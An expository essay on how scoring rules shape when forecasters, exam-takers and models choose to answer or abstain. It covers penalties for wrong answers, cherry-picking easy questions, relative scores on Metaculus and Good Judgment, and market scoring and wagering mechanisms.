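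On a yes-or-no question, a penalty of 4 leads people to decline at the same beliefs as c = 0.84 did for Nadia. The threshold is 80%, so a person answers only if she puts the event's probability at 20% or less, or at 80% or more. But the evaluator learns much less from each answer. With a threshold of 75%, for example, someone who is 76% sure and someone who is 99% sure both just name the outcome they think likelier. The best expected score is now the larger of 0 and (1 + L)u − L, where u is the probability of the likelier outcome, and its graph is two straight pieces. The rule rewards an honest decision about whether to answer, but it is not strictly proper anywhere. An evaluator can get back to a strictly proper rule only by combining many thresholds.

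### The exam penalty

Many multiple-choice exams have deducted 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, where k is the number of options. Putting L = 1/(k − 1) into the formula gives a threshold of 1/k, which is the chance that a random guess is right.

Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* that the inventors of the penalty for wrong answers assumed a student either knows the answer or guesses at random. Random guessing on four-option questions produces about three wrong answers for every right one, so they deducted a point for every three wrong answers. A student who guesses on all 40 questions of such an exam can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0.

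A student who can rule out even one option should guess. On 15 four-option questions with one option ruled out on each, Frary's student expects 5 right and 10 wrong, and gains 1⅔ points. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) concludes that answering is never worse than leaving a blank for someone who wants the highest expected score. Like c = 0.75 in Nadia's contest, the penalty makes a blank worth exactly as much as an answer given with no knowledge, so blind guessing gains nothing on average, but no one has a reason to decline. An examiner who wants students to leave a question blank when they are only 40% sure needs a bigger deduction, such as a full point, which puts the threshold for answering at 50%.

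All this assumes that the student's beliefs are sound. Frary points out that a misinformed student may rule out the correct option and then guess among the rest, losing marks that a more timid student would have kept. Students also may not respond to such penalties in the way that would be best under the formula.

### A fixed payoff is different from leaving the question out

Organisers sometimes say that declining carries no penalty, which can mean two things. They may give a fixed number of points for each declined question and add up the scores on all the questions, or they may drop the declined questions and average the rest. Only the first method gives a definite threshold for declining.

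Suppose a language model faces five questions, with chances of 95%, 90%, 80%, 55% and 35% of getting them right. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining earns 0. The table compares the model's expected accuracy on the questions it answers with its expected total score.

| Questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 71% | −0.8 |
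| The easiest four | 80% | 0.8 |
| The easiest three | 88% | 1.6 |
| The easiest two | 92.5% | 1.4 |
| The easiest one | 95% | 0.8 |

The total is highest when the model answers three questions, because three are above the 75% threshold. The model can decide about each question separately, so adding harder or easier questions wouldn't change those decisions.

As the model skips its hardest questions, its accuracy on the ones it answers keeps rising until only one is left, just as Nadia's average Brier score kept improving. In effect, the model's own average acts as c. Once the model has dropped the two hardest questions, that average is 88%, so the question it would get right 80% of the time no longer seems worth answering.

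Penalising errors doesn't solve this if the organiser still averages only over answered questions. With the penalty of 3, the average per answer is 0.53 for the easiest three questions, 0.70 for the easiest two and 0.80 for the easiest one. Dividing every total by five instead would leave the ranking of the plans unchanged.

An average over answered questions can work if the evaluator adds a second requirement. Franc and colleagues analyse two versions. The evaluator can set a minimum coverage and ask for the fewest errors, or set a maximum error rate among the answers and ask for the most coverage. They prove that the best strategy in both cases is again to answer only when the chance of error is below a cutoff, possibly with a random choice when it equals the cutoff.

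But the cutoff now depends on the other questions in the test. If the evaluator sets a minimum coverage, the model picks the easiest questions, as Nadia would. If the evaluator instead requires 80% accuracy, the model can answer four questions, including one that it has only a 55% chance of getting right, because the easier questions raise the average. So "at least 80% accurate" doesn't mean that each answer has at least an 80% chance of being right.

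### What is silence worth?

Honest answers are optimal at every value of c, so the theory gives an evaluator no reason to choose one value over another. She has to set c by deciding what a missing answer is worth to the person who asked.

Suppose a lawyer asks a model for a precedent. A correct answer saves her half an hour, a wrong one wastes two hours, and "I don't know" neither saves nor wastes time. Because a wrong answer wastes four times as much time as a correct one saves, the model should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. If she could spot a wrong answer after half an hour, the threshold would be 50%. A model that is 70% sure should therefore decline in the first case and answer in the second.

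In practice, the penalties for errors and for declining are often harder to compare. In Chow's earlier paper, *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), the designer assigns a penalty to each kind of decision in advance. Franc and colleagues note that this is difficult when the penalties for errors and rejections are in different units. For example, a hospital would have to weigh a missed tumour against an hour of a radiologist's time. Choe and colleagues also consider a fixed penalty for declining unsatisfactory in some settings, because it is unclear how to weigh abstentions against errors.

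The choice can decide which of two models comes out ahead. When a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and declining t, Moon calculates a model's gain over declining everything as

coverage × (accuracy when answering − t)

Suppose one model answers 90% of questions and gets 80% of those right, while another answers 50% and gets 95% right. At t = 0.5, the first gains 0.27 and the second 0.225. At t = 0.75, the first gains 0.045 and the second 0.10. The first model gains more when t is below about 0.61, and the second gains more when t is above it. The test results don't show which side of that value the evaluator should choose.

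Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm from errors, but they consider it impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They prefer to state a threshold openly, even a somewhat arbitrary one, so that developers know what the test rewards and a single model can adapt to different thresholds. That is a reasonable way to run a shared benchmark, but a hospital and a trivia app looking at the same result at t = 0.75 would each still have to decide whether 75% is the right threshold for its own users.

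## What do people do when they may choose or skip?

In quizzes, people who may choose which questions to answer tend to pick ones they find easy. It is less clear whether forecasters in tournaments do this often enough to change the rankings. Sempere and Lawsen proved that an average Brier score rewards skipping uncertain questions, but their proof only describes the best plan for someone who cares only about the score. Real forecasters may have other aims or never notice the incentive.

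At least one person noticed this while using a prediction tool in a group's Slack chat, and described it in a forum post, *A complaint about using average Brier scores*. Scores matter more at Good Judgment Open, because the company behind it recruits its superforecasters from the top 2% of the platform's users.

Philip Tetlock, one of the leaders of the Good Judgment Project, tells forecasters to focus on questions where hard work is likely to improve their forecasts. These are often not the easy questions, since research can do little to improve a forecast of a near-certain event. A forecaster who took this advice literally might well choose harder questions and end up with a worse average score. The advice can still sound like a recommendation to cherry-pick, and Sempere and Lawsen see a related problem, because a platform that needs answers to particular questions shouldn't reward skill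 at finding easier ones.

### Better forecasters answer more questions

Good forecasters in the Good Judgment Project tended to choose more questions than bad forecasters did, according to the main study of question choice in tournaments, *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017). The researchers extended a statistical model that estimates a forecaster's ability from her forecasts so that it also accounted for which questions she chose. They concluded that data on these choices can improve estimates of ability.

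The number of questions a forecaster chooses to answer can be evidence of skill. Suppose strong forecasters answer 40% of the questions in a tournament, weak ones answer 30%, and a newcomer answers 8 of the first 20. If the two groups are equally common and people decide about each question independently, the organiser can raise the probability that the newcomer is strong from 50% to 61% before any question resolves.

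Good forecasters may still cherry-pick, because how many questions someone answers is different from how hard those questions are. Nadia and Karl's contest fits the finding, since Nadia was the better forecaster and answered more questions, yet Karl had the better expected average. If anything, the finding counts against plain averages, because better forecasters who answer more of a list also answer more of its hard questions, which worsens their averages.

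This also doesn't show why answering more questions and forecasting well go together. Diligent people may both research more and answer more, practice may improve forecasts, and people with bad early scores may lose interest. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, list the number of questions answered as a possible sign of skill, but they stress that such relationships are correlations, useful mainly to organisers looking for talent. Rewarding the number itself would probably make it a weaker signal, since anyone can answer more questions carelessly. Merkle and colleagues, however, suggest that their model could give forecasters a new incentive to take part.

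### Who is missing from the Good Judgment data?

The same team had earlier avoided the problem of question choice by leaving out most of the participants. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues had data on 1,593 people and 199 questions from September 2011 to April 2013. They analysed only the 241 people (15%) who had answered nearly all of 133 questions with two possible outcomes.

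They did this partly because people who answered nearly everything had the most experience, and because two-outcome questions were simpler to model. They also thought answers in the full data were unlikely to be "missing at random", which means that the gaps give no further information about the missing values once everything observed is taken into account. A forecaster who skips a week of questions because she is on holiday leaves gaps of this kind, but one who skips a question because she can't make up her mind does not, since that gap suggests her forecast would have been close to 50%.

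Most methods of estimating skill from incomplete data assume that the gaps are harmless. Merkle and colleagues point out that this assumption would fail if good forecasters could pick out easy questions. An analyst would then have to model the choices and the forecasts together. Merkle and colleagues sketch a way to do this, using one number for a forecaster's ability and another for her tendency to respond.

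Restricting the analysis to 241 people made the gaps unimportant, but the researchers acknowledge that people who answer nearly every question undoubtedly differ from people who don't. The results therefore describe forecasters who had almost no room to choose easy questions, and can't show how much the other 1,352 gained by choosing. Bo, Budescu and colleagues likewise assumed that participants chose strategically, but did not measure whether they did.

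Even these 241 people could choose when to forecast, and the data do show that timing affected difficulty. According to the model's estimates, all but one of the questions became easier as their end approached. In one comparison, two people had similar estimated ability but quite different average Brier scores, partly because one of them had made many of her bad forecasts long before the outcome, and a plain average does not adjust for the added difficulty of forecasting early.

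A direct test of cherry-picking would be fairly simple. A researcher could estimate each question's difficulty from everyone's scores, then check whether the questions each person answered were easier than the ones that person skipped. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for Good Judgment, Metaculus or a later tournament, so the size of the effect on real rankings remains a guess.

### Crowding onto popular questions

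Bennett (2020), in *Metacognitively Wise Crowds*, gives figures on how popular different questions were in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which IARPA asked teams to combine human and machine forecasts of geopolitical events. Bennett's team, SAGE, had about 600 paid workers a week. Each made five forecasts, two of them on questions the worker hadn't answered before. At first, the workers could choose any open question.

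Forecasters tended to choose the same questions. After seven weeks, 54% of their forecasts were on the most popular quarter of the 111 questions, and the figure was 52% in a comparison group run by IARPA. Some of SAGE's other questions had only five forecasters after a week on the platform. This is evidence that people share preferences, but Bennett doesn't report whether the popular questions were easy. People could just as well have preferred questions that were short or about famous countries.

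The crowding wasted a lot of work. Bennett randomly deleted forecasts until no question had more than 75, which removed about half the total. The Brier score of the combined forecasts barely changed, from 0.189 to 0.190, although only 18 questions had resolved by then.

From the eighth week, SAGE workers who wanted a new question had to choose among the ten with the fewest forecasters. By the end of the competition, the most popular quarter of questions had received 40% of SAGE's forecasts and 47% of the comparison group's. SAGE's combined forecasts also improved relative to the comparison group's. On questions open mainly before the change, SAGE scored 0.195 and the comparison group 0.175 (lower is better). On later questions, SAGE scored 0.160 and the comparison group 0.173.

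This is weak evidence for restricting choice. Bennett's test gave a Bayes factor of 0.99, so the data were about equally likely whether or not the gap had really changed. The two periods also had different questions, and SAGE's workers had more practice in the second. The scores are for a whole crowd, so they can't show whether any individual had been improving an average by choosing well.

### How much does choosing raise a score?

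Experiments can answer this more clearly because researchers can randomly assign who gets to choose. Bennett and colleagues recruited people online and showed them 100 general-knowledge questions with two options each, in blocks of 20. Everyone rated the difficulty of every question. Some people then chose five questions from each block to answer, while others answered five that the researchers had picked at random. One experiment used fairly easy questions and another used hard ones, with 83 people in each experiment.

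Participants chose easy questions even though they received a flat payment of $1. The correlation between a question's average difficulty rating and how often people chose it was about −0.9 in both sets. In the easy set, seven questions were never chosen. People also followed their own ratings to some extent. When someone rated a question as easier than others did, they chose it nearly 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

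A third experiment returned to the easy set and let some people choose as many questions as they felt they could answer well. The table shows the average share of correct answers per person, and the share when every question counts equally, however many people answered it.

| Questions | Per person: assigned | Per person: chosen | Per question: assigned | Per question: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
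| Easy set, choose 25 | 67% | 86% | 67% | 79% |
| Hard set, choose 25 | 49% | 54% | 49% | 57% |
| Easy set, choose any number | 69% | 83% | 69% | 76% |

In the first row, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points higher among people who chose their questions than among people who couldn't. The groups were assigned at random, so the choosers almost certainly didn't know more to begin with, though an examiner who compared the two averages would think they did.

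The last two columns help to explain the choosers' 19-point lead. When every question counts equally, they no longer benefit from picking questions that are easy for everyone, and their lead shrinks to 12 points. Those 12 points, roughly two thirds of the advantage, presumably come from people choosing questions they personally knew about. The split is approximate, partly because seven questions had no volunteers. When people choose questions they know about, this helps whoever needs the answers, since each question goes to people who know something about it, but an average score rewards both kinds of choice equally.

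On the hard set, the difference between individuals was too small to be conclusive. When people had no choice, they got only about half of those questions right, which is no better than tossing a coin. Choosing questions only helps people who can tell which ones are easy, and some of these were probably misleading enough to seem easy when they weren't.

People who could choose any number of questions answered 44 on average and were about as accurate as those who had to choose 25. The number they answered varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25. The instructions let them decide what answering "well" meant, and they could not tell from the payment where to stop.

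### Forecasting is harder to cherry-pick than trivia

Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, ran a similar test with real forecasting questions and found no advantage to having a choice. They randomly gave 270 novices a menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25 questions, on topics such as the price of gold or the approval ratings of governments, and asked each to forecast three, so people with a menu of three had no choice. Everyone received $8, and the best 10% of forecasters shared a $500 bonus.

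People with more choice picked more familiar topics, but average Brier scores didn't differ reliably between the menus. On the researchers' scale, people with no choice rated their prior knowledge of their topics at 1.55, while those who could pick from all 25 questions rated theirs at 2.12.

This makes sense if familiar questions aren't necessarily easy. Someone who knows the capital of Mongolia will get a trivia question about it right, but someone who follows the gold market closely may still have little idea which price range gold will be in next month. She would get a better Brier score by forecasting that some unlikely event in a country she has never read about won't happen. To lower her average score, she has to choose questions whose answers are nearly certain rather than questions on familiar topics. Novices answering three questions in an hour may not think of that. Experienced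 forecasters who watch their scores for months have more opportunity to learn it.

The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Each person made only three forecasts, so the averages were noisy, and the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if menu size explained about 4% of the variation in scores. In the data it explained 0.8%. Widmer and colleagues therefore treat their finding as suggestive.

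In a second experiment, 307 people received the three questions they had ranked as most appealing, but some were told that the questions had been assigned at random. Accuracy and motivation were almost identical in the two groups. Merely believing that they have chosen the questions seems to make little difference to people, so if choice improves scores, it probably does so through the questions they end up with.

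### Analysts who drop companies

Professional forecasters also choose what to forecast, and some stay silent because their view is unfavourable. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage*, studied stock analysts, who publish recommendations and earnings forecasts for the companies they follow. Analysts tended to start covering companies they viewed favourably and drop those they viewed poorly. They may not want to annoy a company's managers with a bad rating, or may expect little business from a stock they wouldn't recommend.

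Suppose five analysts privately expect a company's profits to change by +10%, +6%, +2%, −4% and −9%, for an average of +1%. If the two pessimists stop covering the company, the published average is +6%. The three remaining analysts are all honest, but their average is five percentage points above that of the whole group. The data are not missing at random, since the two forecasts are missing because they are low.

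Grading each analyst with a proper scoring rule wouldn't correct the average, because the rule would apply only to published forecasts. The problem also differs from Karl's, because he skips questions on which he expects to score poorly, while a pessimistic analyst may be quite certain of her forecast and expect it to score well.

Surveys of economic forecasters have gaps for more ordinary reasons. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters collects quarterly predictions of growth, inflation and other figures, and its members join, leave and miss rounds. Even if nobody chooses their rounds strategically, someone who took part only in calm years will have smaller errors than someone who forecast through a recession.

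D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2012), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, compared each panel member's errors with those of others forecasting at the same time. They reshuffled forecasts among the members to see how large the differences would be if everyone had equal ability. They found little evidence that the forecasters with the best records were more able than the rest, although a small group did seem to be very poor. Many apparent differences in such a panel may come from luck and timing.

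The gaps also make it hard to weight forecasts by past accuracy. *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (Capistrán and Timmermann, 2009) examined this problem in the same survey. Estimating the weights requires long, overlapping records, and a panel with constant turnover has few of them. A simple average of whoever responded was hard to beat, though correcting it for bias improved it.

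### Skipping in exams

Exams give the best evidence on skipping, because everyone faces the same questions and the examiner can see which ones each person leaves blank. Under the traditional penalty for wrong answers, skipping never raises a student's expected score, so the blanks must have some other cause.

Suppose two students take an exam of 40 questions with four options each, and a wrong answer loses a third of a point. Both know the answers to 20 questions and can narrow each of the others to two options. Mira answers every question, while Jonas answers only when he is sure.

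| Measure | Mira | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score with the penalty | 26.7 | 20 |
| Expected accuracy when answering | 75% | 100% |
| Expected score without a penalty, if both answer everything | 30 | 30 |

Mira and Jonas know the same things. Mira's exam score is much higher, but Jonas is much more accurate on the questions he answers, so both measures partly reflect how willing each student is to guess.

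A dislike of risk could explain Jonas's blanks only if it were very strong, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 20 questions. Mira does worse than Jonas only if she gets fewer than five of her 20 guesses right, a chance of about 0.6%. Jonas may be thinking about each question separately, or he may underestimate how much he knows.

In *To Guess or Not to Guess*, Budescu and Bar-Hillel concluded that it is very hard to write suitable instructions for students who misjudge their own knowledge or who care about something besides their expected score. They recommended counting only correct answers, which gives all students the same reason to answer every question.

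Some students answer questions they should skip. Bennett reanalysed an experiment in which 92 Israeli university students answered 34 ordinary general-knowledge questions and 6 impossible ones, for which all four options were wrong. Students who scored in the top half earned extra course credit. As a group, the 92 students skipped 29% of the impossible questions and 14% of the ordinary ones, so they had some sense of what they didn't know. But 52 of them skipped none of the impossible questions, and only eight skipped all six.

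Students who skipped the impossible questions tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.33), so Atanasov and Himmelstein list skipping them as another possible sign of forecasting skill. But skipping impossible questions correlated much more strongly with skipping ordinary ones (0.86), so students who left blanks seem to have done so on both kinds of question. An organiser who recruited people for skipping impossible questions would therefore get a group that was somewhat more knowledgeable and much more cautious.

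Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, distinguished caution from lack of knowledge in an experiment with practice questions from American history tests. Without a penalty for wrong answers, everyone answered every question. With a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew the material equally well. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions got lower scores.

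Baldiga also measured the participants' confidence and attitude to risk. Men and women were equally confident, and differences in risk attitude explained less than half of the gap in skipping. Skipping in this experiment therefore reflected knowledge, risk attitude, and something that neither risk attitude nor confidence explained.

Chile's national university entrance exam used to deduct marks for wrong answers. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, compared results from before and after the country ended this penalty. Women had skipped many more questions than men under the penalty, and this gap shrank considerably after the change. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest students and in subjects such as mathematics and chemistry. Different students sat the exam in different years, so other changes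 could have contributed. But removing a penalty doesn't change what students know, and the most likely explanation is that some able women had been losing marks by skipping questions they could have answered.

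## Does scoring forecasters against each other solve the problem?

Scoring forecasters against each other removes most of the advantage of choosing easy questions, because everyone who answers an easy question tends to score well on it. But it gives forecasters a different reason to be selective, because they now do best by answering the questions on which they expect to beat the others.

### Subtracting the others' score

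A relative score is a forecaster's score minus the other forecasters' score on the same question, usually their average. Lower Brier scores are better, so the examples below subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the others'. A positive relative score therefore always means that the forecaster did better than the others.

Suppose Nadia, Karl and a third forecaster, Lena, answer two questions, one about an event with a 5% chance and one about a coin flip. Nadia reports the true probability both times. Karl's forecasts are 10 percentage points too high, and Lena's are 20 points too high.

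| | Nadia | Karl | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the 5% event | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Expected Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0575 | 0.0875 |
| Expected relative score | +0.025 | +0.010 | −0.035 |
| Forecast for the coin flip | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Expected Brier score | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Expected relative score | +0.025 | +0.010 | −0.035 |

The coin flip adds about 0.2 to everyone's Brier score but leaves the relative scores unchanged. If an event has probability p, a forecast's expected Brier score is p(1 − p) plus the squared difference between the forecast and p. The p(1 − p) term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so it cancels when their scores are compared. If Karl skips the coin flip, his average Brier score of 0.0575 still looks much better than Nadia's 0.149, but she ranks higher on average relative score, with +0.033 to his +0.010.

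The relative score is still strictly proper. Nadia's report doesn't affect the others' scores, so the report that gives her the best expected score also gives her the best expected difference between her score and theirs.

This argument fails if her own forecast is part of what the organiser subtracts. In an example of its old tournament scoring, Metaculus (2022) had two forecasters say 10% and 20% on the first day of a question, and compared each of them with their joint median of 15%. Someone who believed 10% would have done best to say about 12.5%, because raising her forecast also moves the median further from 10%. The effect is tiny with dozens of forecasters, and the organiser can remove it by leaving her own forecast out of the comparison.

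Metaculus now uses a relative score called the Peer score, which is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome twice the probability that everyone else did gets +69. On each question, the Peer scores of all participants add up to zero.

Metaculus's earlier Relative score compared each forecast with the median forecast. The median is usually better than most of the forecasts that go into it, so most people had negative scores. Metaculus found that this demoralised forecasters and discouraged them from entering tournaments, where not taking part gave a score of zero.

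### What is a skipped question worth?

An organiser who adds up relative scores and gives zero for a skipped question assumes that the forecaster would have done exactly as well as the others. The Good Judgment Project made the same assumption for at least some participants in its 2014–15 season. Anyone who skipped a question received the median score of the group members who had answered it, according to a participant's comment on the forum post *Summary of my participation in the Good Judgment Project*.

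To see that these are the same rule, split a forecaster's average over all the questions into two parts:

average score = (average of the group's median scores) + (sum of her differences from the median) / (number of questions)

The first part is the same for everyone in the group. A skipped question adds nothing to the second part, and an answered one improves it only if the forecaster beats the median. The participant therefore recommends answering any question on which a forecaster expects to beat the median, however hard it looks. Difficult questions may be the best to choose, since other people might be overconfident about them. On four questions where this participant scored badly, the group scored worse, which helped the participant's overall score. After forecasting 36 questions, the participant ranked in the top 20% of the group.

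The post's author had planned to get a better average score by picking questions with predictable outcomes, without realising that the project used the median to fill in scores for skipped questions. The plan couldn't have worked well, because the median forecaster also does well on predictable questions. The author answered 8 of about 100 questions and finished in the middle. Beating the median by 0.05 on 8 of 100 questions improves the overall average by only 0.004.

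Filling in the median also removes the automatic gain from waiting. In the earlier example, Karl improved his expected score from 0.17 to 0.09 by starting on day 51 of a 100-day question, after the news had arrived. If the organiser gives him the median score for the first 50 days, when well-informed people were forecasting 50%, his expected score returns to 0.17. A platform described in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* applied this rule daily, so participants had a reason to join a question as soon as they thought they could beat most of the others.

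Even a forecaster who thinks her own forecast is right can expect to lose to the others if she thinks they know something she doesn't. Suppose a company has already decided whether to close a factory. Lena hasn't heard the decision and honestly says 50%, but she suspects the other forecasters have read about it in the local paper. She expects a Brier score of 0.25 for herself and nearly 0 for them. If she can't see their forecasts, her best choice is to skip the question.

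Forecasters do seem to skip questions this way in practice. A blogger at Entropic Thoughts took part in a Metaculus tournament that scored people against the community median, and reports that some participants got better scores by skipping some of the harder questions. The blogger had made a point of answering all of them.

### Why an average still discourages answers

Relative scores don't solve the problem if the organiser averages them over only the questions each person answered. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster then gains by answering only if she expects to beat her own average relative score, so she may do better to skip a question even when she expects to beat the crowd on it.

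Sempere and Lawsen give an example in which the crowd puts an event at 5% and one forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen. Her perfect forecast beats the crowd's Brier score by only 0.05², or 0.0025. (They halve this figure, which doesn't affect the argument.) They report that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by at least 0.05 on average, so a good forecaster would reduce her average lead over the crowd by sharing what she knows.

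The next table shows how the choice of ranking changes the best plan. Nadia expects to beat the others by 20, 12, 6 and 2 points on four questions, and to lose to them by 5 points on a fifth. She answers them in that order. In the last column, the organiser averages her scores, first adding zeros to make three scores if she has answered fewer than three questions.

| Questions answered | Sum | Average | Average with zeros added |
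|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 38 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 35 | 7 | 7 |

Summing the scores leads her to answer every question on which she expects to beat the others, while taking the plain average leads her to answer only one. Adding the zeros raises that to three, but gives her no reason to answer the fourth.

Metaculus considered much the same options when it designed a leaderboard for people who prefer to concentrate on fewer questions. Its plain average had put lucky people with fewer than five questions on top, and a minimum of 30 had favoured those who had answered just over 30. Metaculus disliked that the results depended so much on the exact minimum, and that someone who missed it by one question would drop out of the ranking. It chose to add imaginary questions with a score of zero until everyone had at least 40. Someone who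 averaged +100 on four lucky questions would get +10, behind someone who averaged +20 on forty. A forecaster with 29 questions would stay in the ranking but keep only 29/40 of her average.

The zeros amount to a guess that a forecaster with a short record is probably close to average. That is sensible for someone who has answered four questions, and it means luck helps much less. But the ranking behaves like a sum only up to the fortieth question and like an average after that. Metaculus acknowledged that this might discourage people who cared only about this leaderboard from answering some questions.

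Questions that people joined late caused a further problem. Suppose a forecaster has answered 40 questions with an average Peer score of +20. She joins another one halfway through and beats the others by 20 points until it closes. Because the first half counts as zero, her score on the question is +10, and her average falls to 810/41, or 19.8, even though she has forecast as well as before. Since 2024, Metaculus has divided the sum of a person's Peer scores by the sum of her coverage, so a question she joins halfway through counts as half a question. Under this rule, her average is 810/40.5, or 20. If a forecaster's total coverage is below 30 questions, the platform treats it as 30.

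Arriving late no longer counts against her under the new rule, but her score is still an average. If she forecasts a question from start to finish and beats the others by 10 points, her average falls to 19.8. Metaculus has considered letting people decide, before their first forecast on a question, whether it should count towards this leaderboard. People could then answer any question without risking their average, so the platform would collect more forecasts. But the ranking would be less informative, because they could choose to be ranked only on their favourite questions.

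Since March 2024, Metaculus has added up each participant's Peer scores in tournaments, counting a skipped question as zero. It divides the prize money in proportion to the square of the total, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Someone with 200 points therefore wins four times as much as someone with 100, which makes each extra question more valuable to people who have already answered many.

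Squaring a forecaster's total can reward her for taking risks. The average of the squared total equals the square of the average total plus the variance, so she can raise her expected prize by increasing the variance. With many independent questions, the square of the average total grows much faster than the variance, and the incentive to gamble becomes negligible. This is why Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

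Prizes for rank distort forecasts more directly, and can do so even when the relative score that determines the rank is strictly proper. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five questions in which a perfect forecaster competed against 30 others. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she forecast honestly, and 17.3% of the time when she misstated how uncertain she was on two of the questions.

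### Copying the crowd

A forecaster who can see the others' forecasts can do better by averaging them than by skipping the question. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a third, who knows nothing about the question, copies their average of 40%. The Brier scores are as follows.

| Outcome | Average score of the two | Score of the copier | Copier's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 0.40 | 0.36 | +0.04 |
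| It doesn't happen | 0.20 | 0.16 | +0.04 |

The copier gains 0.04 whatever the outcome. The gain equals the variance of the other people's forecasts, so it is zero only when they all agree. Sempere and Lawsen use this property to show that anyone scored against the others' average score should copy the average forecast instead of leaving a question blank. The copier also never does worse than the others' average under the log score.

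Betting schemes that compare people's scores have the same weakness. In *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out that when participants disagree, someone can guarantee themselves a profit with any forecast in a certain range. The rewards therefore don't always go to the best-informed people.

The organiser can remove this unearned gain by comparing each forecast with the crowd's combined forecast, as Metaculus' old Relative score did. Someone who copies the median then scores exactly zero, but that can still be a very good result if most people score below zero. Under the old tournament rule, each person's share of the prize money depended on coverage as well as accuracy, so a copier with a score of zero and full coverage could do well. Metaculus calculated that a bot copying the median would have come first in the Trade Signal Tournament and won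 about 15% of the prize pool.

To prevent this, Metaculus began hiding the community median for a while after a question opened. In tournaments with such a hidden period, only forecasts made during it counted towards coverage, so a bot that waited to copy the median won nothing. A bot could instead forecast 50% during the hidden period and copy the median afterwards. Metaculus estimated from data on two tournaments that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's lifetime would have put this bot in the bottom half of the ranking.

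Hiding the community forecast for as long as a question is open would stop copying, but Metaculus also exists to publish forecasts that people can use. On most questions the hidden period lasts two or three days. Metaculus also has "spot" versions of its scores, which by default count only the forecast each person has standing when the community forecast first appears, so forecasters can't gain by copying it or by having more time to update.

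Sempere and Lawsen suggest averaging each forecaster's ordinary Brier scores over all the questions, using the community median as their forecast until they make their own. Someone who skips a question then gets the same score as someone who copies the median, so nobody has to copy it by hand. There would presumably be fewer stale copied forecasts, which slow a crowd's response to news.

Competition creates other problems that absolute scores avoid. A forecaster can improve her relative score by making the others worse, for instance by opening fake accounts that give bad forecasts on the questions she answers. More commonly, she can keep useful information to herself. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with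 prize money, after realising that sharing information brought no benefit.

### When choosing questions is useful

Someone who wants good forecasts but doesn't need to rank forecasters may be glad that they choose which questions to answer. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the market's forecast. Someone who has no opinion or agrees with the price doesn't trade, which leaves the price unchanged. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, notes that traders focus on the topics where they think they know most, and that those who overrate their expertise lose money.

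Ordinary markets need at least two people who want to trade. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they don't, nobody will bet against her, and the price will never reflect her information. Hanson's solution is the market scoring rule, in which the market always displays a current forecast that anyone may replace. When the outcome is known, each person receives the score of her own forecast minus the score of the one she replaced.

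Suppose the market starts at 50% and pays according to 1 minus the Brier score. Lena changes the forecast to 30%, and Nadia then changes it to 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the three forecasts score 0.75, 0.91 and 0.99. Lena receives 0.16 and Nadia 0.08. If it happens, they score 0.75, 0.51 and 0.19, so Lena pays 0.24 and Nadia pays 0.32.

Nadia can't change the forecast she replaced, so she still expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes. If the current forecast is q and she believes p, she expects to gain (p − q)² by changing it to p. Bob expected the same amount from Alice's contract when q was Alice's own forecast. If Nadia agrees with the current forecast, repeating it earns her nothing, the same as not taking part. The sponsor pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's. Starting from 50%, that is at most 0.25 per question, however many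 people take part.

A wagering mechanism does without a sponsor. Participants each state a forecast and put down some money, and the organiser then redistributes the money according to their scores. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, analyse a version in which each person's profit is

wager × (own score − average score, weighted by wagers)

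For example, Nadia wagers $20 on a forecast of 10%, while Karl and Lena wager $10 each on 30% and 50%. The event doesn't happen, so their scores are 0.99, 0.91 and 0.75. The weighted average is 0.91. Nadia makes $1.60, Karl breaks even and Lena loses $1.60.

The average here includes Nadia's own score, but only as one part, so raising her score still raises her profit. Fake accounts don't help her, because she would have to put money on their bad forecasts and would lose at least as much as she gained. Staying out is the same as wagering nothing. Lambert and colleagues prove that a participant who reports honestly never expects to lose, whatever she wagers. The proof takes the other people's forecasts as given, so it doesn't account for Lena's suspicion that her rivals have read the local paper.

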